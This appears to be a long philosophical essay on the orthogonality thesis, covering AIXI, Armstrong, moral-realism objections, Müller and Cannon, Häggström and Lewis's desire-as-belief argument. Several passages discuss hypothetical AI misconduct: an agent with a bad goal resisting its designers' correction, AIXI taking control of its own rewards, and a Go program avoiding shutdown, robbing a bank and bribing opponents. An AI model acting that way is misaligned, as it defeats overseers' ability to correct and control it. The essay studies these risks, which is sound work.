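Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, it will only change itself in ways that are also optimal by its original utility function. It might rewrite its code to run faster, for instance. The proof holds whatever the utility function rewards, whether paperclips or human welfare, but it assumes that the agent understands what its modifications would do. It also implies that a realistic agent with a badly chosen goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

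Some philosophers deny that a rational agent has to protect its current goals, as Gandhi does. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because the failure comes only after it no longer has the goal.

A critic on the forum LessWrong replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she decides not to press it, the critic argues, she is irrational at that moment, because she wants a blue wall and her choice will prevent it.

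The critic seems right about anyone who wants the wall to be blue regardless of what she wants tomorrow. Someone who wants only to satisfy whatever desires she has at the time could skip the button without making a mistake. But the orthogonality thesis requires only that some rational agents can protect their goals, not that all of them do. In the same discussion, Southan accepted that a pure egoist might want to remain one.

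A more serious limitation of the Gandhi story, which Geraschenko pointed out in the comments on the Arbital article, is that an agent may want to keep its goal but be unable to become very powerful while keeping it. An agent attached to circular preferences might refuse to give them up and stay weak as a result. The story also doesn't address what happens when other agents would reward a change of goal. It supports the claim that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer would stay one, but it can't show that such an agent is possible.

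### Designs that accept any reward

Defenders of the thesis can point to explicit designs. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical formula for an agent that repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a reward. The agent doesn't know what kind of world it is in. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's introduction to the theory, assumes only that some computable process generates what the agent experiences.

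AIXI therefore considers every such world at once and gives more weight to simple ones. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the world ν, then ν starts with a weight of 2^−K(ν). A world that takes 10 bits to describe gets eight times the weight of a world that takes 13. AIXI then picks the policy π, a complete plan for how to respond to anything it might observe, with the highest value of

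V(π) = Σ 2^−K(ν) × V(π in ν), summed over every computable world ν

where V(π in ν) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that world. As AIXI makes observations, worlds that predicted them badly count for less and less.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is the best possible agent in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all the worlds with these weights. It doesn't get the highest reward in every world, and an agent built for one particular world might do better there.

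Armstrong argues that someone could pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, for instance by giving AIXI a reward for each paperclip. Since AIXI works with whatever reward signal it receives, he concludes that the thesis seems true "in the extreme theoretical case".

A problem with this is that AIXI's goal is the reward, not the paperclips. In a 2012 draft, Armstrong wrote that AIXI would work for any utility function. A commenter objected that it can maximize only a signal that arrives through its senses, and the published version refers to reward signals instead. The difference matters if AIXI can take control of its own rewards, because it would then have no further reason to make paperclips. A sceptic could fairly say that AIXI has the same final goal whatever its designers reward.

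Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, partly fix this by replacing the total reward with a utility function over the whole history of the agent's actions and observations. The function must be continuous, which roughly means that a long enough stretch of the history determines its value to within any chosen margin. They prove that a best policy then always exists. The weights on possible worlds don't depend on the utility function, so agents with the same initial beliefs can have entirely different goals. However, an agent still can't directly want something that never shows up in its history. It could want to see as many paperclips as possible, which is different from wanting as many as possible to exist.

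The larger problem is that no computer could run AIXI. Computable versions exist, but they need vast amounts of computing power. Researchers have also described agents that can reason about and rewrite themselves while keeping their goals. Arbital reports that, as of early 2017, the latest of these needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. For a statement of size 10, a doubly exponential formula such as 2^(2^n) gives more than 10^308 steps.

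All these designs leave the choice of utility function open. Arbital argues that someone who thinks all AIs will end up valuing conscious life must therefore hold the odd belief that researchers can make the designs efficient for protecting conscious life but not for making paperclips. That belief isn't absurd, because practical systems often become efficient by specializing, as Deep Blue did with its built-in knowledge of chess, and some goals could allow better shortcuts than others. The designs are strong evidence for the weak form if "possible" includes agents with unlimited computing power. They are much weaker evidence for the strong form, which is about how much a goal reduces an agent's efficiency.

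### What someone who denies the thesis must believe

Armstrong uses a thought experiment to try to extend the argument from impossible agents like AIXI to ones that could exist. In it, an agent with unlimited computing power and some goal G tries to design an AI that could run in our universe and pursue G as well as possible. If it succeeded, the resulting AI would be highly intelligent and could exist.

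A person who denies the thesis has to say that the designer would fail. Armstrong lists seven things that such a person must believe about at least one goal G:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
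4. A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G itself would fail.
5. Any alien society would fail as well.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, could produce a highly efficient agent that pursues G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong considers all of these claims extraordinarily strong. He also says that they all follow from the first, so the list shows how much the first claim rules out but adds no new evidence. Someone who already had a reason to think that no efficient paperclip maximizer could exist would readily say that every attempt to build one would fail.

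The claim about a rich human society is different, because people know something about what motivated societies can do. If a powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless it made paperclips, humanity would make a lot of paperclips. Armstrong counts the society as the algorithm with goal G. But its people would want to make paperclips only to survive, so a critic could accept that they would succeed and still deny that any intelligent agent could want paperclips for their own sake. Like the story of the paying aliens, the list therefore relies on a step from wanting something as a means to wanting it as an end.

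Armstrong has another argument that avoids some of this difficulty. An Oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If a human-level AI with goal G were attached to an Oracle, it could ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best served G. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. A critic who denies that this is possible has to say that nobody could build an Oracle, or that the human-level AI would lose its goal or choose badly when it heard the answers. The first option is hard to defend, since any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. The second is more promising for those who think that knowledge of what is right can change what an agent wants.

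A commenter on the 2012 draft suggested that an agent might need philosophical ability, meaning skill at confusing problems that are hard to state precisely, to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability might lead every agent that had it to adopt the same goal. Armstrong replied that he wanted to show that this was very unlikely, not that it was impossible. The commenter thought "very unlikely" was too strong. Nobody in the exchange gave a convincing reason to expect such convergence, but nothing in Armstrong's list rules it out. In the published paper, Armstrong says that his arguments don't prove the thesis for agents that humans could build, though they make it more likely.

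### Could a brilliant mind believe that 2 + 2 = 5?

An argument for the thesis proves too much if it would also show that a brilliant mind could believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital applies this test to each argument.

The number of possible minds does not by itself show that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Among so many minds, there is presumably one that believes 2 + 2 = 5, but we would expect it to be weak, or to need a lot of special machinery to keep the mistake from spreading to its other beliefs. Someone who thinks that wanting paperclips is just as bizarre can say the same about a paperclip maximizer.

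The argument from pay is stronger, because getting arithmetic wrong handicaps an agent in a way that wanting paperclips doesn't. If aliens paid people to act as if 2 + 2 = 5, the people who did it best would keep the correct sum in mind.

Agents don't generally protect their beliefs from change in the way that they protect their goals. Someone who thinks the sky is green won't want to start believing that it is blue, because she expects that belief to be false, and this resembles Gandhi's refusal of the pill. But an agent that thinks the sky is probably green also knows that a camera would give one reading under a green sky and another under a blue one, so it has a reason to look and to change its mind if the reading is blue. A paperclip maximizer has no similar reason to let a camera decide whether it goes on wanting paperclips, since it wouldn't expect that to lead to more of them.

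Explicit agent designs pass the test most clearly. Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI accepts any continuous utility function, whereas nobody has described a simple, effective agent that accepts any answer to 2 + 2. These designs also exclude the circular preferences that troubled Geraschenko, because no utility function can represent such preferences.

Armstrong's list is less persuasive, because most of its items become reasonable if one replaces "has goal G" with "believes that 2 + 2 = 5". A sensible person would accept that no efficient algorithm believes this, and that a society that spent a million years trying to build one would probably fail. The exception is again the item about a society that pursues G itself, because paying people to make paperclips works, while paying them to be wrong about arithmetic makes them worse at other things. Most of the support for the strong form therefore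 comes from the comparison with paid work, and the explicit designs add support for agents with unlimited computing power.

### Goals that don't fit

Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. Another of his examples relies on Kurt Gödel's discovery that any consistent system of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic has a true statement, called its Gödel statement, that the system can't prove. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. Becoming more intelligent wouldn't help, because the goal would then refer to a version more intelligent still.

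Other goals specify how the agent must think. Arbital gives the example of making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. The thesis is about goals that concern results, so it doesn't cover this one, which can't be met by results alone.

A goal can also be too complicated to use. An agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly act on it. A commenter on Armstrong's draft argued more generally that if there are uncountably many goals, any system of finite descriptions can express only a vanishing fraction of them. In that strict mathematical sense, almost no goal could belong to any agent. The commenter suggested defending an "Upscalability thesis" instead, the claim that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, then a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. This is closer to what people usually argue about,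 which is whether intelligence prevents an agent from having certain goals.

Contradictory goals are less of a problem for the thesis than they seem, because an agent can want something impossible, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. Armstrong's example is the goal of disproving, within classical logic, the rule that "A" and "if A then B" together imply "B". An intelligent agent would quickly see that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. Arbital describes the consistent but hopeless goal of making a certain scrambled summary of the quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible. An agent with this goal would get nowhere, but neither would anyone whom aliens paid to pursue it, so it isn't a counterexample to the strong form of the thesis.

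A design may also be unable to have a goal that another design could have. AIXI, for example, can't have goals about the world outside its senses. Wyeth and Hutter describe a goal that has no best policy, even for their more general version of AIXI. An agent that values later rewards as much as earlier ones can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, but waiting one more step always gives slightly more, and never pressing gives nothing. An agent could still press at step 1,000,000 and get 0.999999, so it can pursue this goal intelligently, though not optimally.

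With so many exceptions, defenders could be tempted to stop counting something as a goal whenever it causes trouble. Geraschenko warned that if "any goal" means any goal a powerful agent can have, the thesis is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about what those goals are. The example of the paying aliens helps guard against this, because one can pick a goal in advance and ask whether people could pursue it effectively for pay. If they could, but no comparably intelligent agent could have it as a final goal, the strong form of the thesis is false.

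### Christiano's doubts about efficiency

Christiano (2015) was surprised by how confident readers of the Arbital article were when they voted on the thesis. His first objection to 99% confidence was that "arbitrarily powerful" is ambiguous. It could describe a crude search with unlimited computing power, or an agent that uses limited resources very well. He thought the second reading was the one that mattered for forecasting, since any physical system has limited resources. Explicit designs such as AIXI are evidence mainly about the first reading. He thought the only robust argument for the thesis was the one for agents with unlimited computing power, and even that seemed to him "a bit dicey".

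Yudkowsky would have accepted an agent that was 95% efficient, but Christiano wanted any gap in efficiency to shrink towards zero. He suggested several ways a gap could remain.

A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, some of which would spread and interfere with its overall goal unless it constantly worked to stop them. An agent with simpler values might be able to skip this work and let its character drift. Alternatively, the most useful algorithms might naturally optimize something like a reward signal, so directing them at anything else would always use a fixed share of the agent's resources.

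Christiano's third suggestion was about the space a goal takes up. If a goal takes up only 0.0000001% of a system's storage, it can't directly shape what the system's smaller parts do. That doesn't matter if those parts can work the same way whatever the goal is. If they can't, complicated goals will put a system at a greater disadvantage than simple ones. The system could store a short pointer to a complicated goal, such as "whatever is written in that envelope", but even the pointer might be longer than the simplest goals. Christiano didn't put much weight on any one of these suggestions. He thought people understood so little about such systems that he would have doubted the 99% even without an example.

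Yudkowsky asked whether an agent with human values that was 95% efficient would be at much of a disadvantage. Christiano thought the loss would be "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic". He imagined two competing projects, the more productive of which takes over the world. If each project's productivity typically varies by a factor of two through luck, a 5% handicap lowers a project's chance of winning from 50% to about 48%. The handicap matters more when there are more competitors, and when the contest is longer, because luck then tends to average out.

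He still preferred the stricter standard. In his experience, it is easy to argue carelessly that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%.

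## Whether knowing what is right would change an agent's goals

Armstrong's arguments left open the possibility that some kinds of knowledge change what an agent wants, and moral knowledge is the obvious candidate. A paperclip maximizer that became intelligent enough to understand why killing people for raw materials is wrong might stop wanting to do it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) calls this argument the "motivating belief objection".

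### What the objection needs

The objection combines three premises:

- Moral realism: there are objective moral facts.
- Discovery: a sufficiently intelligent agent would find out what those facts are.
- Moral internalism: anyone who understands what is right is thereby motivated to do it.

If all of these claims are true, a sufficiently intelligent agent would be motivated to do what is right, whatever it wanted at the start. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because philosophers dispute each claim and the objection needs all of them.

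If moral realism is false, the agent has no objective moral facts to discover. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) explains that moral error theorists hold that moral statements are systematically false, often because they think such statements presume objective moral properties that don't exist. Even if moral facts exist, the agent might not discover them, and if internalism is false, it could know them without changing its goals. Häggström imagines an AI that wants only to win at the board game Go and learns that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments. Its likely reaction is "so what", because it cares only about Go.

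The motivation also has to be strong enough to affect what the agent does. *Meta-ethics and AI* gives the example of someone who feels compassion for homeless people without forming any plan to help them. An agent whose compassion for human suffering was this weak could still turn people into paperclips.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% towards externalism, the view that a moral judgement need not motivate the person who makes it. If opinions on the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both realism and internalism, as the objection requires. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably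 lower. Even among internalists, many hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

### Why an intelligent agent might discover morality

Some moral realists compare moral facts with mathematical ones. Nobody can see or touch a prime number, but an AI able to take over the world would surely know a great deal of mathematics. These realists think it would be odd if general reasoning gave the AI access to abstract facts in mathematics and failed only in ethics.

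The comparison with mathematics is of limited help because an agent that wants paperclips needs correct mathematics to run its factories. A plan for making paperclips seems unlikely to fail because the planner was wrong about whether cruelty is bad, as long as it was right about how people react to cruelty. Philosophical Disquisitions makes a related point using the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection rewards beliefs that help a creature survive, whether or not they are true. Skill at getting what one wants may likewise not bring true beliefs about every subject. Even if the comparison did show that agents would discover moral truths, it wouldn't support internalism, because learning that 17 is prime doesn't make anyone want anything.

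*Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai, 2014) relies instead on Gewirth's argument, which would make respect for others a requirement of logic. The argument goes roughly as follows. Anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as worth achieving. Acting for any purpose requires freedom and some degree of well-being, so the agent must claim a right to both. It claims this right simply because it is an agent with purposes, so it would contradict itself if it denied the same right to other agents.

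Kornai wants researchers to turn the argument for Gewirth's principle into a proof that a computer can check. No AI can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its goals and however it rewrites itself, and he hopes that such a proof would restrict AIs just as reliably. He estimates that keeping humanity safe would require an error rate of at most one in 10^64 logical operations, while he puts the rate of serious errors in mathematics and physics at no less than one per million papers.

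But violating Gewirth's principle only makes an agent contradict itself, unlike trying to square the circle, which always fails. Kornai admits that people live with contradictions all the time. He also worries that AIs might not recognize humans as agents whom the principle protects, given how often humans disregard it themselves.

A paperclip maximizer might avoid the contradiction. It needs freedom to make paperclips, but it can predict that it will make fewer if humans interfere, and act on that prediction without claiming that anyone has a right to anything. If Arbital is correct that such a machine deals only with factual questions, the machine never takes the step that would commit it to respecting other agents.

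### Intelligence without moral insight

Bostrom answers the objection by suggesting that moral insight may require something other than intelligence in his sense. He illustrates this with Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit stipulates that the man has no false beliefs. The man knows that he will be the one who suffers the pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a calendar. He predicts nothing wrongly, so better predictions wouldn't cure him, and if he is irrational, the fault is in what he wants.

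Bostrom applies the same reasoning to ethics. An agent might be flawless at choosing means to its ends and still lack some other faculty that full rationality requires. So even if every fully rational agent would understand the moral facts and necessarily be motivated by them, this one might not be. It would be defective by a philosopher's standards, but people would still have to deal with everything its planning allowed it to do.

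Critics doubt that a mind vastly cleverer than any human would use its intelligence only to choose means. They expect it to notice that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Parfit's man already knows this and still doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays, so critics who insist that more intelligence would make him care are assuming what they set out to prove. A moral realist can agree with Bostrom that more intelligence need not change an agent's goals. Reasoning can help an agent remove contradictions from its values, but wanting only paperclips involves no contradiction, so a perfectly coherent agent could be completely wrong about what matters.

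Evidence that moral insight can't be separated from other mental abilities would help the critics more. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If he is right, engineers might find it difficult to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems. But as Dung notes, Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. His evidence comes only from humans and bears mostly on the developmental claim.

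### Calling the machine unintelligent

According to Arbital, most philosophers who call themselves internalists now mean that when someone says an action is right, she is partly claiming that it motivates her. The objection depends on a much stronger view, which Arbital calls "universalist moral internalism": that what is right motivates every possible mind that understands it.

Anyone who is tempted by the view has to decide what to think about the paperclip maximizer. Arbital lists six options:

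- The reasoning about the paperclip maximizer contains a hidden flaw.
- The machine isn't really intelligent, even if it builds Dyson spheres.
- The machine doesn't truly understand what is right, even if it predicts with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about it.
- The machine's mind must be defective in a way that makes it less capable.
- Nothing is right or wrong, because no moral argument could move every mind.
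- Universalist moral internalism is false.

Denying that the machine truly understands morality doesn't change what it would do, and neither does refusing to call it intelligent. We therefore can't learn anything from either about which machines could exist.

A hidden flaw or a loss of capability would be different, because an engineer could in principle observe its effects. A real handicap would count against the orthogonality thesis itself, but anyone who argues for one ought to say what the machine would be bad at and why. The case for concluding that nothing is right or wrong is weak. It assumes that a true moral argument must persuade everyone, and Arbital points out that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't care about that assumption either.

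Dung arrives at a similar view of internalism by considering amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but aren't moved by it. An amoralist could be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good ethical advice. Internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to keep her promises, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people consider obligatory. A superintelligence could likewise declare that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalists would conclude only that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement, and Dung remarks that this is no comfort.

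This defense of internalism weakens the discovery premise. If being motivated is part of what it means to understand morality, internalism is true by definition, but an intelligent machine might learn everything the professor knows and never reach that understanding. If understanding morality means knowing what the professor knows, the machine would probably manage it but might remain as unmoved as she is. The objection succeeds only if some kind of moral understanding is both unavoidable for a powerful mind and certain to motivate it.

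### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who worry about human extinction from AI use "intelligence" in two senses without noticing. Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual argument from two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

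The premise about control is plausible because writers describe an AI that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. The premise about goals is plausible because the same writers describe an ability to find effective means to a given end, which is instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon accept each premise under its own sense of intelligence but deny that the two together support any conclusion about extinction.

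They try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. The problem with making both premises about general intelligence is that humans can reflect on and revise their goals. A person raised to count grains of sand could come to see that this is a waste of a life. An AI that outperformed humans at nearly everything should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the AI would be dangerous. A superhuman chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. It would become a threat only if it could reason about things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponents' psychology. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no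 reason why a machine that can think like the general would not also question its final goal.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. People who worry about AI expect it to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. But they don't seem to expect it to realize that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary.

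The line can still be drawn on principle, according to whether the program would need a new motive. A program that wants only to win already has a reason to think about power stations, because being turned off would affect whether it wins. It also has a reason to think about promises when breaking one would make it lose a game. But it would need a new motive to give up winning for something more important.

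The thesis also allows that the program could think about ethics. Bostrom's claim is about which final goals an agent can have, though Müller and Cannon read it as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. As Dung puts it, a superintelligence might answer the question of what it ought to do better than anyone else and still not care about the answer.

### Häggström on revising a final goal

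Müller and Cannon challenge their opponents to say whether an intelligent agent would be unable to reflect on its goals, or unwilling, or would reflect without revising them, or would revise them without acting on the result. Häggström answers with four claims about a superintelligent AI:

- It would be able to reflect on its final goals, since humans can and it surpasses them.
- It would sometimes do so, though how often is an open question and may depend on its design.
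- It would rarely or never revise a final goal as a result, except in special situations that involve other agents.
- It would act on whatever goals it had after reflecting, because an AI's goals are simply what it acts to achieve.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that the agent would rarely revise its goals, which rests on the same reasoning as the story of Gandhi and the pill. A paperclip maximizer that wondered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal would still judge the change by how many paperclips it would produce.

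The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and apply a more fundamental measure of value. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He concedes that this reply is a little circular, because it assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable final goal like maximizing paperclips. Critics who believe in the Tall Order dispute that assumption.

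His answer to the Go example is better. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. The Go program can consider whether killing all humans "has negative utility", other things being equal. If "utility" means the number of games it wins, and the killing wouldn't change that number, the correct answer is that the utility is zero. The program might fail to reach the conclusion that Müller and Cannon want because it is intelligent enough to recognize that the conclusion is false.

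They could reply that by "bad" they mean objectively bad, not bad for winning at Go. Häggström accepts that this might change the result, but only if objective moral facts exist, the program would discover them, and they would motivate it. The complaint about two kinds of intelligence depends on the same three premises as the motivating belief objection, so it gives no separate reason to doubt the orthogonality thesis.

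Why humans revise their goals still needs some explanation. Häggström suspects that people don't see clearly what their final goals are, so they try out various ambitions until one suits them. Dung suggests comparing an AI's final goal with basic human drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise on reflection. Both suggestions are speculative, but the weak form of the thesis depends on neither, since it allows for some intelligent agents to change their goals.

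Häggström credits Armstrong with a helpful picture of the disagreement, in which an agent's final goal may change over time and trace a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, such paths can end almost anywhere, whereas if the Tall Order is true, they all end at the goal that morality prescribes. There could also be a limited number of endpoints, in which case designers would have to start an AI with a goal that leads to a good one.

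If all agents' goals converged on a single endpoint, the thesis would be false, but humans would not necessarily be safe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether the true morality might be to maximize pleasure. A machine that followed it would convert matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximize pleasure. Kornai similarly worries that moral machines might decide to start afresh with one "Noah" family. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks people should give it some probability, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

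### Lewis's "desire as belief" result

If Lewis's mathematical argument had worked, it would have directly undermined the internalist premise by showing that a rational agent's desires can't always match its beliefs about what is good.

Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, begins with a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is affable, sensible and an old friend of one of the voters. Meane is the opposite, but is slightly better at philosophy. The voter chooses Meane, apparently against all her desires, because she believes that this would be good. An opponent of Hume would say that her belief alone moved her. Lewis answers that some desires are warm, such as wanting a friend for a colleague, and others are cold, such as wanting to hire the best candidate. Cold desires, he argues, can move people too.

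He then examines the thesis that a rational agent wants something exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. Let P stand for the agent's probabilities, as before. Let V(A) be how much it wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let A° be the proposition that A would be good. The argument takes five steps:

1. Suppose that desire always equals belief in goodness, so V(A) = P(A°).
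2. Suppose also that learning that A is true doesn't change how much the agent wants A. Later writers call this assumption Invariance.
3. Desire must still equal belief in goodness after the agent learns that A is true. At that point, its desire for A is P(A° | A), the probability that A is good given that A is true.
4. By Invariance, the agent's desire for A is the same before and after, so P(A° | A) = P(A°). In other words, A and A° are probabilistically independent: learning that A is true tells the agent nothing about whether A is good.
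5. Ordinary learning can destroy this independence, and the two suppositions then contradict each other.

Suppose the voter thinks there is a 50% chance that the department will hire Meane and a 50% chance that hiring Meane would be good, and that neither is evidence about the other. The four possible combinations then have a probability of 1/4 each. A reliable colleague tells her that at least one of the two statements is true. She rules out the combination in which both are false, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each.

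Hiring Meane is good in two of the remaining three combinations, so P(A°) has risen to 2/3. The department hires Meane in two of the three, and the hire is good in only one of those, so P(A° | A) is still 1/2. If her desire equals her belief in goodness, it is now 2/3 and will drop to 1/2 if she hears that Meane has the job. This drop violates invariance, yet she did nothing irrational in believing a reliable colleague. Lewis concluded that, except in trivial cases, desire can't always equal belief in goodness.

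### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, showed that the contradiction can be avoided. They divide each possible world into ordinary facts and facts about value, and consider an agent who treats the two as probabilistically independent. For this agent, learning an ordinary fact never changes a belief that is purely about value. Its desires for ordinary facts can therefore equal its beliefs about their goodness without violating Invariance. The colleague's tip caused trouble because it mixed a claim about the department with a claim about what is good.

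Bradley and List agree with Lewis that some assumption must be given up if the truth of A is sometimes evidence about whether A is good. They think Invariance is the natural one to give up in such cases, because an agent that learns something relevant to the value of A should be willing to change how much it wants A.

This construction is awkward for anyone who expects intelligence to lead to morality. An agent of this kind could learn all of physics and psychology without changing its beliefs about value. To find out what is right, it would need a different kind of evidence, which being good at predicting the world wouldn't provide.

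Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that Invariance is false in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used. In that theory, the desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of surviving the day, and the news that she will survive is worth 10 to her, while the news that she won't is worth −10. The average is 0, the value of no news. If her chance rises to 90% and the gap between the two values stays at 20, they become 2 and −18, whose probability-weighted average is again 0. Once she is certain to survive, hearing so is worth nothing. Learning that something is true therefore usually changes its desirability. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, another attempt to refute the thesis, also depends on Invariance, according to Bradley and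 Stefánsson.

They also refute the simple thesis on the ground that goodness comes in degrees. In their example, Ann and Bob fall overboard and may drown. A friend is almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob, but she wants both saved about twice as much as she wants either one saved. If desire equalled belief in goodness, she would have to assign a probability of nearly 2 to the claim that saving both is good, and no probability can exceed 1.

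Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a version with degrees, in which a rational person wants something to the degree that she expects it to be good. If she thinks a rescue is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 4, she should want it to degree 7. Bradley and Stefánsson show that this is consistent with decision theory, as long as the content of claims about value isn't fixed.

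So it seems that a coherent agent can want things in proportion to how good it believes them to be. This removes one possible defence of the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't give critics an argument against it, because the mathematics doesn't define "good". Bradley and Stefánsson point out that A° could also stand for the claim that A would satisfy the agent's own desires, and that followers of Hume could accept the resulting rule. A paperclip maximizer for which "good" meant "produces paperclips" would satisfy Broome's rule. To rule out such an agent, a critic would have to show that every highly intelligent agent forms the same beliefs about objective goodness, and that none can plan well while ignoring them.

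## Where beliefs and preferences are hard to separate

Lewis and his critics disagreed about how desires relate to beliefs, but they all assumed that an agent's beliefs and desires could be listed separately. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor doubts that this is true of real agents. In 2024 she proposed the obliqueness thesis, according to which greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same.

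Jessica Taylor's term "oblique", meaning slanted, comes from Bostrom's graph of intelligence against goals. If the two are orthogonal, an agent can become more intelligent without its goals changing. If goals converge completely, intelligent agents lie along a single diagonal line, and you could tell what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. In the oblique case, an agent's goals shift as it becomes more intelligent, but where they end up depends partly on where they started.

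Taylor argues that real agents may not divide into separate beliefs and goals, as people who accept the orthogonality thesis often imagine. In their picture, all sufficiently intelligent agents come to agree in their beliefs because they are investigating the same world, while their goals stay where they began. Taylor guesses that values are about three degrees away from full convergence, though she admits that it isn't clear what this number measures. One reader thought 60 degrees was more likely, based on evidence no weaker than hers.

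### Land's claim that goals converge

Taylor was partly responding to the English philosopher Nick Land, who believes that goals do converge. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had described several "basic AI drives", including self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources, which almost any final goal would give an agent a reason to pursue. Bostrom would call these instrumental goals. Land claims on his blog that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes" (quoted in Pollack 2017, *Of Machines and Monkeys*). He says that every final goal in nature is an instrumental goal that has grown out of proportion.

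People may well have come to value friendship this way, since ancestors with friends probably left more descendants. But someone who now values friendship for its own sake has a final goal, whatever produced it. If instrumental goals can come to be valued for their own sake, the process Land describes creates new final goals and gives us no reason to think that only the drives on Omohundro's list are real.

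Pollack grants that loyalty, justice and love may have begun as adaptations. He adds that if there is no higher purpose in nature, he is free to choose whatever goals he likes, including the happiness of human societies. This position is much closer to the orthogonality thesis than to Land's view.

Land also rewrites the story of Gandhi and the pill. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee, because only someone who had taken it could follow the reasoning. Land thinks refusing is self-defeating, because anyone who defends a value as more important than thinking has to use thinking to defend it.

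A paperclip maximizer could make this choice without valuing thought for its own sake. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 paperclips without the pill. With the pill, it expects to make 10,000 if it still wants paperclips afterward and none if it doesn't. It should take the pill if it has more than a 10% chance of keeping its goal. It trusts its own reasoning about what the pill would do, but it judges the result in paperclips. It could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent, such as a series of small improvements that it can check one at a time.

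If 100 such agents each had a 70% chance of keeping their goal, all of them would take the pill and about 30 would end up wanting something else. This gives some support to obliqueness as a prediction, since agents may knowingly risk their goals to become more capable. It doesn't show that those 30 would all want the same thing.

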